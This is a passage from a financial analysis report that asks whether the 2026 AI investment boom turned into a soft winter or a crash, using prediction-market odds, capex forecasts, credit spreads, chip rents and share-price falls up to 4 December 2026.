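- TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro, all hardware suppliers, closes 50% below its record.

On 16 June, CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* recorded a Polymarket price that implied a 20.4% chance of a bust in 2026. The price fell to 12% in August and 6% on 10 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Traders had become only a little calmer, because most of the fall came from the shorter time left in the year. If the daily risk had stayed at its June level, the price would still have dropped to about 14% in August and 9% in October.

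The October figure came within days of the market's peak. 24/7 Wall St. told readers that it carried weight because traders had real money at risk, but in June the question had just 235 traders and about $15,000 available to trade against. Polymarket's traders also missed the fall in Nvidia's shares in October. *Polymarket Traders Missed Nvidia's October Drop. Here's What They Predict for November* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that they had previously called the direction of the shares correctly nearly 79% of the time across hundreds of questions.

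By the end of November, chip shares had probably fallen far enough to meet the condition on the semiconductor fund. Nvidia had fallen to 48% below its peak, just short of its threshold, and then recovered a little. The traders who bet against a bust may therefore still win, even though chip investors have lost nearly half their money.

A separate question, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, covers government bans, agreements among developers and sabotage. In September 2025, traders using play money put the chance of this happening by a 2031 deadline at 24%. The question resolves "yes" only if people take significant action intended to pause AI and capability gains appear to halt for at least 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay does not come close to meeting those conditions.

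### The odds on one scale

These probabilities look further apart than they are, because the deadlines differ so much. If the risk is the same every year, a probability $p$ over $T$ years corresponds to a yearly risk of

$$r = 1 - (1-p)^{1/T}$$

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Deadline | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, June 2026 | Three of six events | 20.4% | End of 2026 | 34% |
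| Polymarket, October 2026 | Three of six events | 6% | End of 2026 | 24% |
| Remmelt, March 2025 | Large fall in AI investment and shares | 70% | August 2029 | 24% |
| Play-money traders, September 2025 | Deliberate pause, a year without progress | 24% | 2031 | About 5% |
| Abramovitch, May 2025 | Revenue collapse at two of three companies | 4% | End of 2026 | About 2% |
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Annual AI investment halves | 5% | 2030 | Under 1% |

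Remmelt and the Polymarket traders implied the same yearly risk, although Remmelt sounded alarmist and the traders sounded relaxed. The Polymarket figure is fragile because it extrapolates from 82 days to a year, and traders may have known of no likely trigger before January. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the forecasts cover different events. Share prices play a large part in the forecasts at the top of the table, while the bottom two concern revenue or total investment, which have halved quickly much less often.

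### Warnings from 2018 to 2024

In June 2018, worry about a third AI winter led Anthony to propose an index of it. The 79 forecasters who took part collectively predicted a value of −0.632 for the end of 2021, and the actual value was −0.5. Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2018, but no winter followed. Spending on the largest training runs was still doubling every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates Grunewald used in 2023, and models could complete increasingly long tasks.

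Eden's warning came after another bad year for Nvidia's shares, which fell about 60% during 2022. ChatGPT had appeared that November, and the spending boom of the following years did more than anything else to discredit his forecast. Nvidia's shares have halved twice since 2018 while AI development continued, which is a reason not to read too much into one company's share price.

Remmelt quotes a more testable warning from August 2024, in which an AI researcher was 80% certain that current methods could not plan and reason efficiently. He wrote that he would be surprised if investment lasted unless the leading companies made plausible progress on reasoning in the coming months. The companies largely met that condition. They soon released models trained to reason step by step, and capability scores have risen faster since late 2024 than before. The researcher may still have been right that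 the methods are inefficient, which is close to Ord's complaint.

There have been too few of these failures to prove much about the next warning. In 1984, Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter, and his description would have looked wrong for the next three years.

### The 95% claim of August 2025

Talk of an AI winter resumed in August 2025, largely because of a claim that 95% of companies' generative AI projects had produced no return. The claim came from a July report by Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at industry conferences.

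The 95% figure covers only specialised AI tools built for particular business tasks, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. About 60% of organisations had considered such a tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable effect. So about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes organisations that never tried. Many more organisations, around 40%, had deployed general chatbots.

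The study's design was also too weak to support a precise figure. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents two or three of the 52 organisations. Managers who answer a survey at a conference aren't a random sample. The researchers looked for a measurable effect about six months after a pilot, so a tool that saved staff time without changing the accounts could count as a failure. NANDA also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended similar tools.

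The broader finding that few companies could point to profits from AI was probably right. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* reported that only 15% of managers responsible for AI decisions had seen AI raise their organisation's operating earnings in the past year, and that fewer than a third could link its value to profit and loss.

But spending and capability both rose sharply over the following year. The hyperscalers' quarterly capital expenditure more than doubled. The best models had a time horizon of about two hours that August, and by May 2026 their time horizons were too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February, according to the figures under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*.

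Anyone who sold AI shares because of the study missed more than a year of gains. When the shares fell in October 2026, analysts mainly blamed borrowing costs and local opposition to data centres. Weak returns at ordinary companies may have contributed to the loss of confidence, but they were a poor guide to its timing.

### Two forecasts for 2026

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, predicted that companies would delay a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending until 2027. It expected finance chiefs to become more involved in AI purchases and to demand proof of a return.

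Total spending doesn't show whether companies delayed a quarter of their planned spending, as Forrester predicted. Suppose a company spent 100 in 2025 and planned to spend 200 in 2026. If it delayed a quarter of the plan, it would spend 150, still 50% more than in 2025. That is about the growth Gartner forecast for 2026, so spending could have boomed even if Forrester was right. Nobody has published a reliable comparison of companies' plans with what they spent, so the prediction remains unproven. If it was right, the delayed orders could support spending in 2027, provided companies don't cancel them.

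In December 2025 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, predicted in *AI in 2026* that 2026 would be a "Year of Delays". He expected many data centres to fall behind schedule and people to push back their forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), but use of AI to keep growing quickly.

He expected the delays to come from suppliers. TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. Generators, cooling units and skilled builders were also scarce. An AI data centre takes about two years to build, so the projects announced in 2024 were due around 2026. He said the sign of delays would be cloud companies putting new chips into storage.

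| Cahn's forecast for 2026 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres fall behind | Local opposition alone ended at least 20 projects in the first quarter, but capital spending doubled | Partly right |
| People push back their dates for AGI | Benchmark scores sped up, and Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development | Wrong so far |
| Use keeps growing | AI companies' revenue rose rapidly | Right |

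Cahn's forecast was more useful than a general warning because he treated buildings, capability and use separately. Construction delays barely reduced spending on equipment. He was least accurate on capability. Many people had mistaken a few months of disappointment in 2025 for a change in the trend.

### How often press warnings come true

According to McGeever, researchers from Cambridge University and London Business School used language models to read 795,964 articles that The Economist published over 170 years and build a monthly index of bubble talk. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months. Collapses followed about 5.7% of the time, so the warnings overstated the danger by a factor of three and a half.

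Unusually intense warnings still had some predictive value. The Nasdaq tended to do worse than the broader S&P 500 over the next 12 and 24 months, even after the researchers allowed for valuations, past returns and interest rates. McGeever cautions that the long slump after the dotcom bust probably skews that result. The researchers also estimated a probability as high as 97% that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September 2026, above the level at the 2000 peak. However, the study became news only after prices had fallen.

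If the chance of a major fall in share prices is 5.7% every six months, and each half-year is independent, the chance over five years is about 44%. Someone who predicts such a fall within five years therefore has close to an even chance of being right without knowing anything about AI. A forecast that AI investment will halve by a given date is much harder to get right by luck, and of the people discussed here, only Grunewald gave a figure for that.

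## Which signs separate a soft winter from a crash, and what do they show in late 2026?

Most forecasters never named a measurement that would prove them right or wrong. By early December 2026, AI shares had been falling for two months, and cloud companies, chip makers and lenders had published new figures. The table sorts the signs that separate a soft winter from a crash into six groups, with readings up to Friday 4 December 2026. No standard thresholds exist, so the ones here extend the report's earlier definitions of a soft winter and a crash. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

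| Sign | What it measures | Reporting delay | Fits a soft winter | Fits a crash | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (ECI, time horizons) | The best result any model has reached | Days for test scores, months for time horizons | New records, but with yearly gains of half the old size or less | No new record for a year, the nearest thing to a crash | ECI record of 174 on 9 November; a rival matched it ten days later |
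| Installed compute and chip rental prices | Working capacity, and how badly customers want it | Days for rents, about a quarter for capacity | Capacity grows more slowly; rents fall by up to 30% a year | Rents halve within a year and machines stand idle | CoreWeave largely sold out through 2027; rents for older chips up 30–50% in a quarter |
| Capex and supplier orders | Spending on equipment, and promises to spend | A month or two; plans for 2027 come in late January | 2027 capex above 2026's $730 billion, with much slower growth | Capex heading below $365 billion by 2028 | $202 billion in the third quarter, up 108% |
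| Revenue and use | What customers pay | A month or two for listed companies; leaks for private ones | Run rates grow more slowly | Run rates halve | OpenAI flat at about $50 billion since September; Google Cloud up 103% |
| Credit | What lenders charge, and whether they still lend | Hours for CDS and bonds, weeks for funding rounds | Borrowing costs more, but new loans find lenders | CDS above 1,000 basis points at several large borrowers, and new loans fail | CoreWeave about 1,170, Oracle 385; a new CoreWeave loan drew more than twice the orders it needed |
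| Share prices and attention | What investors expect, and how much people talk about it | Seconds for prices; nobody counts attention regularly | A fall of less than half | A fall of half or more across the industry | Nvidia 43% below its peak, the S&P 500 about 8% |

The 30% limit on rents allows for the normal ageing of chips. Hardware improves about 1.4-fold a year, so a new chip does the same work for about 29% less than one bought a year earlier. The rent on the old chip should drop by roughly that much even when business is good, and only a much faster fall would point to a glut.

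Record capital spending and rising use of AI two months after a peak in share prices fit a crash about as well as a soft winter, as the railway and telecom busts showed. The signs that reflect new decisions should differ early: whether lenders make new loans, what customers pay to rent a chip this month, and how much the cloud companies plan to spend next year.

Attention may be a misleading sign at first. Falling share prices make news, so the number of news stories would probably rise in the opening months of a bust.

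### From the October peak to 4 December

Nvidia reached a record value of about $5.7 trillion around the start of October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Trouble appeared in the credit market before most shares fell. By 15 October, the yearly price of insuring the neocloud CoreWeave's debt had passed 1,000 basis points. An S&P Global analyst generally takes that level as a sign of distress (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*).

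Most of the big cloud companies reported third-quarter results in the last week of October, confirming that three of the four hyperscalers were spending more cash than they brought in. Singh, in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*, puts Amazon's shortfall at nearly $35 billion, compared with a surplus of $430 million a year earlier. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over. Alphabet's shares had their worst day since listing in 2004, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. The Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy index of large companies, fell 3.5% on 30 October and 6.7% over the month.

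Some of that week's losses had causes other than doubts about demand for AI. Google's search revenue grew 12%, down from 19% in the first quarter, and some investors worried that AI-assisted search was helping people avoid advertisements. Intel's shares fell 29% after a weak forecast that it blamed on the PC market and bottlenecks in its factories. The AI build-out had made memory scarce and PCs expensive, so strong AI spending was part of Intel's problem.

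On 3 November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters supported restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots on data centres. The Dow Jones index rose 3% the next day. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost 9.3%. AMD, its main rival in AI chips, lost 17.3%. GE Vernova, which sells power equipment to data centres, lost 7.5%.

CoreWeave's results then started a short rally, and its shares gained about 31% in a week. But the slide resumed later in November, when Nvidia's own troubles added to the industry's. Officials were investigating how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Nvidia rehired Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares jumped, but they fell 6% on 24 November.

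By 25 November, Anthropic's shares were trading well below the $83 price of its record-breaking Nasdaq offering a few days earlier, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds reached almost 18% that day. Dell's shares fell 7.2% even though it had raised its annual forecasts for the third time in the year.

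Buyers returned at the end of the month. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports the S&P 500 at 7,404 on 1 December and quotes an analyst who thought sellers were "running out of ammunition". But a trader quoted in AWP's *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) put part of the rally down to investors buying back AI shares to close their bets against them.

On 3 December senators questioned Huang about the chips. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one session in Tokyo (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). In New York, Nvidia fell 7.8% and the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to close at 7,297 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

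The American market as a whole fared better on 4 December than the headlines suggested. The S&P 500 ended that week 0.42 points lower than it had begun and, after a month of large daily swings, only 0.8% below its close on 5 November. La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026) puts its gain for the year to date at 6.6%. Losses were much larger in Asia and among chip makers, neoclouds and Oracle.

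### Record spending and sold-out chips

Company accounts alone pointed to a boom in autumn 2026. The hyperscalers' capital spending and Nvidia's quarterly revenue had both roughly doubled in a year. Revenue rose 328% at the memory maker SK Hynix and 41% at TSMC, according to NDTV Profit. Analysts raised their forecasts of TSMC's 2027 earnings by 7% in a month, but cut their target prices for its shares.

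Rents are better evidence of demand than chip purchases, since a cloud company can buy chips nobody needs but can't easily charge more for them. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that rental prices for CoreWeave's older Nvidia chips, Ampere and Hopper, rose 30% to 50% in the third quarter. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was "largely sold out through 2027". Oracle kept 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher.

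In a glut, the oldest chips should lose their customers first. Their rents are rising instead, which also weakens, for now, the complaint that cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over too many years. A four-year-old chip that rents for more than it did when new is clearly still commercially useful.

These figures come from sellers and are already becoming dated. Oracle's are from a call on 10 September, before shares began to fall. A television host relayed a claim that CoreWeave had ten times more demand for 2027 than it could serve, but that figure may include the extra orders buyers place when goods are scarce.

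Like the suppliers' contracts, the revenue figures overlap, because a dollar that OpenAI raises from investors and pays to Oracle counts again when Oracle buys chips. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion and Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% to $46 billion, according to NDTV Profit, and both companies have large contracts with Anthropic. So the supplier figures are reliable evidence of what laboratories and cloud companies spend, but weaker evidence of what the final customers will pay for.

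### Is the 2027 forecast already falling?

Two estimates of the largest cloud companies' 2027 capex have circulated since the shares fell. On 7 November The Tribune reported a consensus of $1.04 trillion, quoted by the investment bank Jefferies. On 27 November the broker JM Financial gave $935 billion. Side by side, the two figures look like a 10% cut in three weeks.

These figures don't establish a cut, because they come from different brokers, who may average different analysts and treat leased equipment differently. Showing a cut would require two figures from the same broker on different dates, and neither report includes an earlier figure of its own. Still, some analysts seem to be lowering their forecasts. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said on 11 November that the build-out to 2030 might cost $3 trillion to $4 trillion instead of the $7 trillion her side had projected,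 and Jefferies thinks spending could fall short of the consensus.

The gap between the estimates also matters less than it seems, because both lead to the same label. The table compares possible 2027 totals with JM Financial's $730 billion estimate for 2026 and with the third-quarter pace.

| Capex in 2027, $ billion | Change on 2026 | Average per quarter, $ billion | Compared with the third quarter of 2026 |
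|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 (Jefferies' consensus) | +42% | 260 | +29% |
| 935 (JM Financial) | +28% | 234 | +16% |
| 808 (third-quarter pace continues) | +11% | 202 | 0% |
| 730 (same as 2026) | 0% | 183 | −10% |
| 365 (half of 2026) | −50% | 91 | −55% |

Either estimate would make 2027 a soft winter for capex, with spending at a new high and growth far below the recent 108%. Even if the companies held quarterly spending at its current level, the 2027 total would exceed 2026's. But if they spent just 10% less per quarter than in the third quarter, the yearly total would stop growing, and a deeper cut would shrink it. A crash would require cutting quarterly spending by more than half.

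Existing spending commitments make such a cut difficult in the short run. Meta's have risen to $825 billion and Alphabet's exceed $1 trillion, according to Singh. Much of that is for leases and equipment over many years, so a sudden stop in 2027 would be harder than a gradual retreat by 2029.

### Lenders have sorted the borrowers

Credit markets react as fast as stock markets and separate strong companies from weak ones more clearly. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth*, a Reuters analysis of 110 bonds, compares how much the bonds' spreads (the extra interest they pay over safe government bonds) rose in three months.

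| Borrower | Median rise in spread over three months, basis points |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Chip makers | 30 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| CoreWeave (unsecured bonds) | 557 |

Lenders' views of the four richest buyers are much the same as before, but lenders have become much more worried about companies that must borrow now and collect rent later. AI companies still sold over $500 billion of debt in 2026. Hyperscalers sold $279 billion of it, more than 2.5 times what they sold in all of 2025.

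A CDS price can be turned into a rough chance of default. If insurance costs a fraction $s$ of the debt each year, and lenders would recover a share $R$ after a default, the chance of default within five years is about

$$P = 1 - e^{-5s/(1-R)}$$

Traders usually assume that $R$ is 0.4. At Alphabet's price of 84 basis points at the end of October, the formula gives about 7%. CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high* reports that Oracle's price reached a record 384.87 on 4 December, which gives 27%. The distress line of 1,000 gives 57%. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a German market report, puts CoreWeave's price at about 1,167 on 1 December, which gives 62%.

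These percentages are too high as forecasts, because sellers of insurance charge extra for holding a risk that could go wrong all at once. They are more useful for comparison. Quotes vary by source and by hour. Eastmoney's *AI债务风险骤升* (2026) reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt briefly reached 1,534 on 25 November, after its largest one-day rise on record. By 1 December it had fallen by about a quarter.

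CoreWeave's accounts show why lenders are nervous. *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives the company's third-quarter operating profit as $207 million and its net interest bill as $846 million. CoreWeave owed $47.5 billion at the end of September, with nearly $11 billion due in 2027. In nine months it spent $23.6 billion on property and equipment while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, so it has to keep finding new lenders.

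CoreWeave is still finding lenders. In the first week of December, investors placed orders for more than $10 billion of its loan of about $4.3 billion. The loan's interest rate is about 3 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, while the company's ordinary bonds yield up to 18%. The loan is better protected because its lenders can claim the Nvidia chips that serve a contract with Meta. They expect Meta's payments to cover the debt, so they are mostly judging Meta's ability to pay.

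On this evidence, credit is harder to get but still available. CoreWeave's ordinary bondholders still have reason to worry, because every new loan backed by chips leaves fewer unpledged assets for them if the company fails. CoreWeave says it will avoid further unsecured borrowing through 2027 at these prices, and its management expects existing sources of money to last the next year.

Oracle matters more because it is larger and much closer to the hyperscalers. S&P rates it BBB−, one step above junk. Many funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, so a downgrade could force them to sell when other buyers were also nervous. Oracle said in November that it had raised all the money it needs for its OpenAI contract. That removes one danger, but it is still unclear whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

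### Two flat months at OpenAI

OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as at the end of September and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* attributes these figures to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts.

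NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* estimates OpenAI's target at about $62 billion. To reach it from $50 billion in one quarter, OpenAI would have had to grow 24%, a pace that more than doubles the total in a year. Instead, it did not grow for two months. That is too short to count as a soft winter, but growth had been the main argument for the spending.

The reported cause is a poor reception for GPT-6.2. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra had matched the record ECI score in November, so the company's capability and revenue signs diverged within a few weeks. Either customers had little use for the extra ability, or they could get it elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have also cut prices on some models, so use may have grown while revenue stayed flat. If prices fell by a fifth, use would have to rise by a quarter to keep revenue level.

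OpenAI replied that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing rapidly. The third quarter came before the stall. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of the total, so it would have to grow enormously to close the gap by itself.

OpenAI had also missed targets before December. Besides the monthly sales targets it missed early in the year, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed in April that it had failed to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Sales then grew strongly for months. Those misses did not mark the start of a crash, which is a good reason for caution about reading December's miss as one.

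Investors in OpenAI have become harder to please, though. The company had set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. That is still far from a failed round, and OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. But it has committed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year from 2027, so that money would not last very long unless sales grew.

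Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether customers moved to Anthropic or stopped buying more. The difference matters to suppliers because only a general pause would reduce total demand for chips. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish regular accounts, so its next results should help show which happened.

### How much of the fall was about AI?

Analysts disagree about what drove the autumn's losses. JM Financial denied that earnings were the problem, but Kyle Rodda of the trading firm Capital.com thought fear of weak AI revenue had driven the whole sell-off. The daily record can be used to partly test these explanations, because the possible causes did not all change at the same time.

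Interest rates did not trigger either of the sharp drops in American shares. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell on both days, from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November and from 5.08% to 5.02% on 4 December, and falling yields normally support share prices. Higher rates may have done slower damage over the autumn by raising borrowing costs for everyone, but they account for little of what the weakest companies pay. On 1 December CoreWeave's bond yielded 16.17%, of which 11.28 points were its spread, the extra yield investors demand over government bonds. Most of the rise in its borrowing costs since early autumn reflects doubts about CoreWeave itself.

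The wider economy does not explain 4 December well either. American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, a bad surprise that could have pulled down every industry. Yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, and London's main index passed 11,000 points for the first time, according to Entrevue (2026). The losses were concentrated in technology. Bitcoin also fell by almost a tenth after warnings about the security of encryption, so a general retreat from risky assets may have added to the losses.

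Politics better explains the share price falls on 5 November, two days after the elections, when makers of chips and power equipment dropped most. Limits on construction would slow the build-out, which points towards a soft winter in installed compute. They would also protect rents at existing data centres, but CoreWeave's shares fell 9.8% that day because its business depends on building more.

Nvidia's troubles offer the cleanest comparison. On 4 December, the company also had to admit that it would file its quarterly report late because of a board inquiry into Huang's personal relationship with a woman named Alice Huang and possible breaches of export controls. If the scandal had driven its shares, Nvidia should have fallen much further than its rivals. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026), a German market report, gives the closing moves:

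| Company | Change on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% |
| Oracle | −9.4% |
| AMD | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Microsoft | −3.7% |
| Alphabet | −2.2% |
| Amazon | −1.7% |
| Meta | −0.3% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

AMD and Broadcom lost as much as Nvidia did, though they had no scandal. The comparison isn't perfect, because AMD might have gained customers from Nvidia's difficulties, which would have limited its fall. But the order of the table follows dependence on OpenAI fairly closely, from CoreWeave and Oracle at the top to Meta, which runs its data centres mainly for itself. Anthropic reached a record high less than two weeks after trading below its offer price, which would be unlikely if investors had lost faith in AI demand altogether.

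So that day's fall was mainly about AI, particularly OpenAI and the companies that rely on it. JM Financial's view that earnings were not the problem was reasonable on 27 November but harder to defend a week later, at least for those companies. Chip makers' profits had still not fallen.

### Which readings have reached crash levels

Of the six groups of signs, only shares and credit have readings at crash level, and only for some companies. The falls below are measured from each 2026 peak. The figures for 4 December use Nvidia's record price of $243.37 from *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026) and the Nasdaq Composite's October record, calculated from its close on 5 November.

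| Shares | Fall from peak | Measured | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, SoftBank | About 65% each | Late November | Crash |
| Kospi (South Korea's main index) | 48.5% | Late November | Contraction |
| Nvidia | 49% at its lowest, then 43% | November, 4 December | Contraction |
| American chip index | 40.1% | Late November | Contraction |
| Taiex (Taiwan's main index) | 23.3% | Late November | Contraction |
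| Nasdaq Composite | 12.4% | 4 December | Contraction |
| S&P 500 | 8.1% | Late November | Contraction |

Micron and Oracle had also lost more than half of their value, and Nvidia had come within three dollars of doing so. American chip shares had already crashed by the looser 40% test that Greenwood and colleagues used for whole industries, and about as quickly as in their typical case. The S&P 500 has fallen so little that "contraction" overstates the decline.

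Nvidia now trades at about 13 times its expected profits, the lowest in five years by JM Financial's figures, and some accounts put it below ten times after 4 December. A price that low makes sense only if many investors expect the profits to shrink or fear that the forecasts are wrong. They could be right, but no large buyer has yet announced a cut in orders.

CoreWeave's credit is past the distress line, Oracle's is less than halfway to it, and the hyperscalers' is far from it. Rents, capital spending, total revenue and capability were all at or near record levels when last measured.

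### What reports next

The next readings arrive in this order:

- On 9 December the Federal Reserve decides on interest rates. Traders put the chance of a quarter-point rise at about 95%, so the rise itself should change little. Its forecasts for 2027 matter more to indebted companies.
- In mid-December Oracle reports its quarterly results. Its contracted future revenue stood at $664 billion at the end of August, and Boursorama's *Wall Street : OpenAI et Nvidia font dérailler le rebond* counts more than $300 billion of OpenAI's orders in it. A drop would be the first sign of a large customer taking back an order.
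- On 21 December Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100. Funds that track the index will have to buy its shares, so a rise around that date would be weak evidence about its business.
- In late January the big cloud companies publish their results for the fourth quarter and their first spending plans for 2027.

Delayed server deliveries could distort Nvidia's January figures. The company has reportedly asked its partners to hold back some servers for compliance checks, which could delay shipments by more than eight weeks. Nvidia's revenue and its customers' capex could then dip for a quarter even though demand hadn't changed, and the missing purchases would appear later in 2027. Chip rents would help show whether late deliveries or weaker demand had caused the dip, since a delay should raise rents and a loss of demand should lower them.

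Plans for 2027 that total between $800 billion and $1 trillion would confirm a soft winter in capex that year. A total below $730 billion would be a contraction, and probably a shock, because suppliers have planned for much more. Even a high total would not rule out a cut for 2028, which would probably appear first in chip makers' order books, much as the railway bust appeared first in Parliament's approvals.
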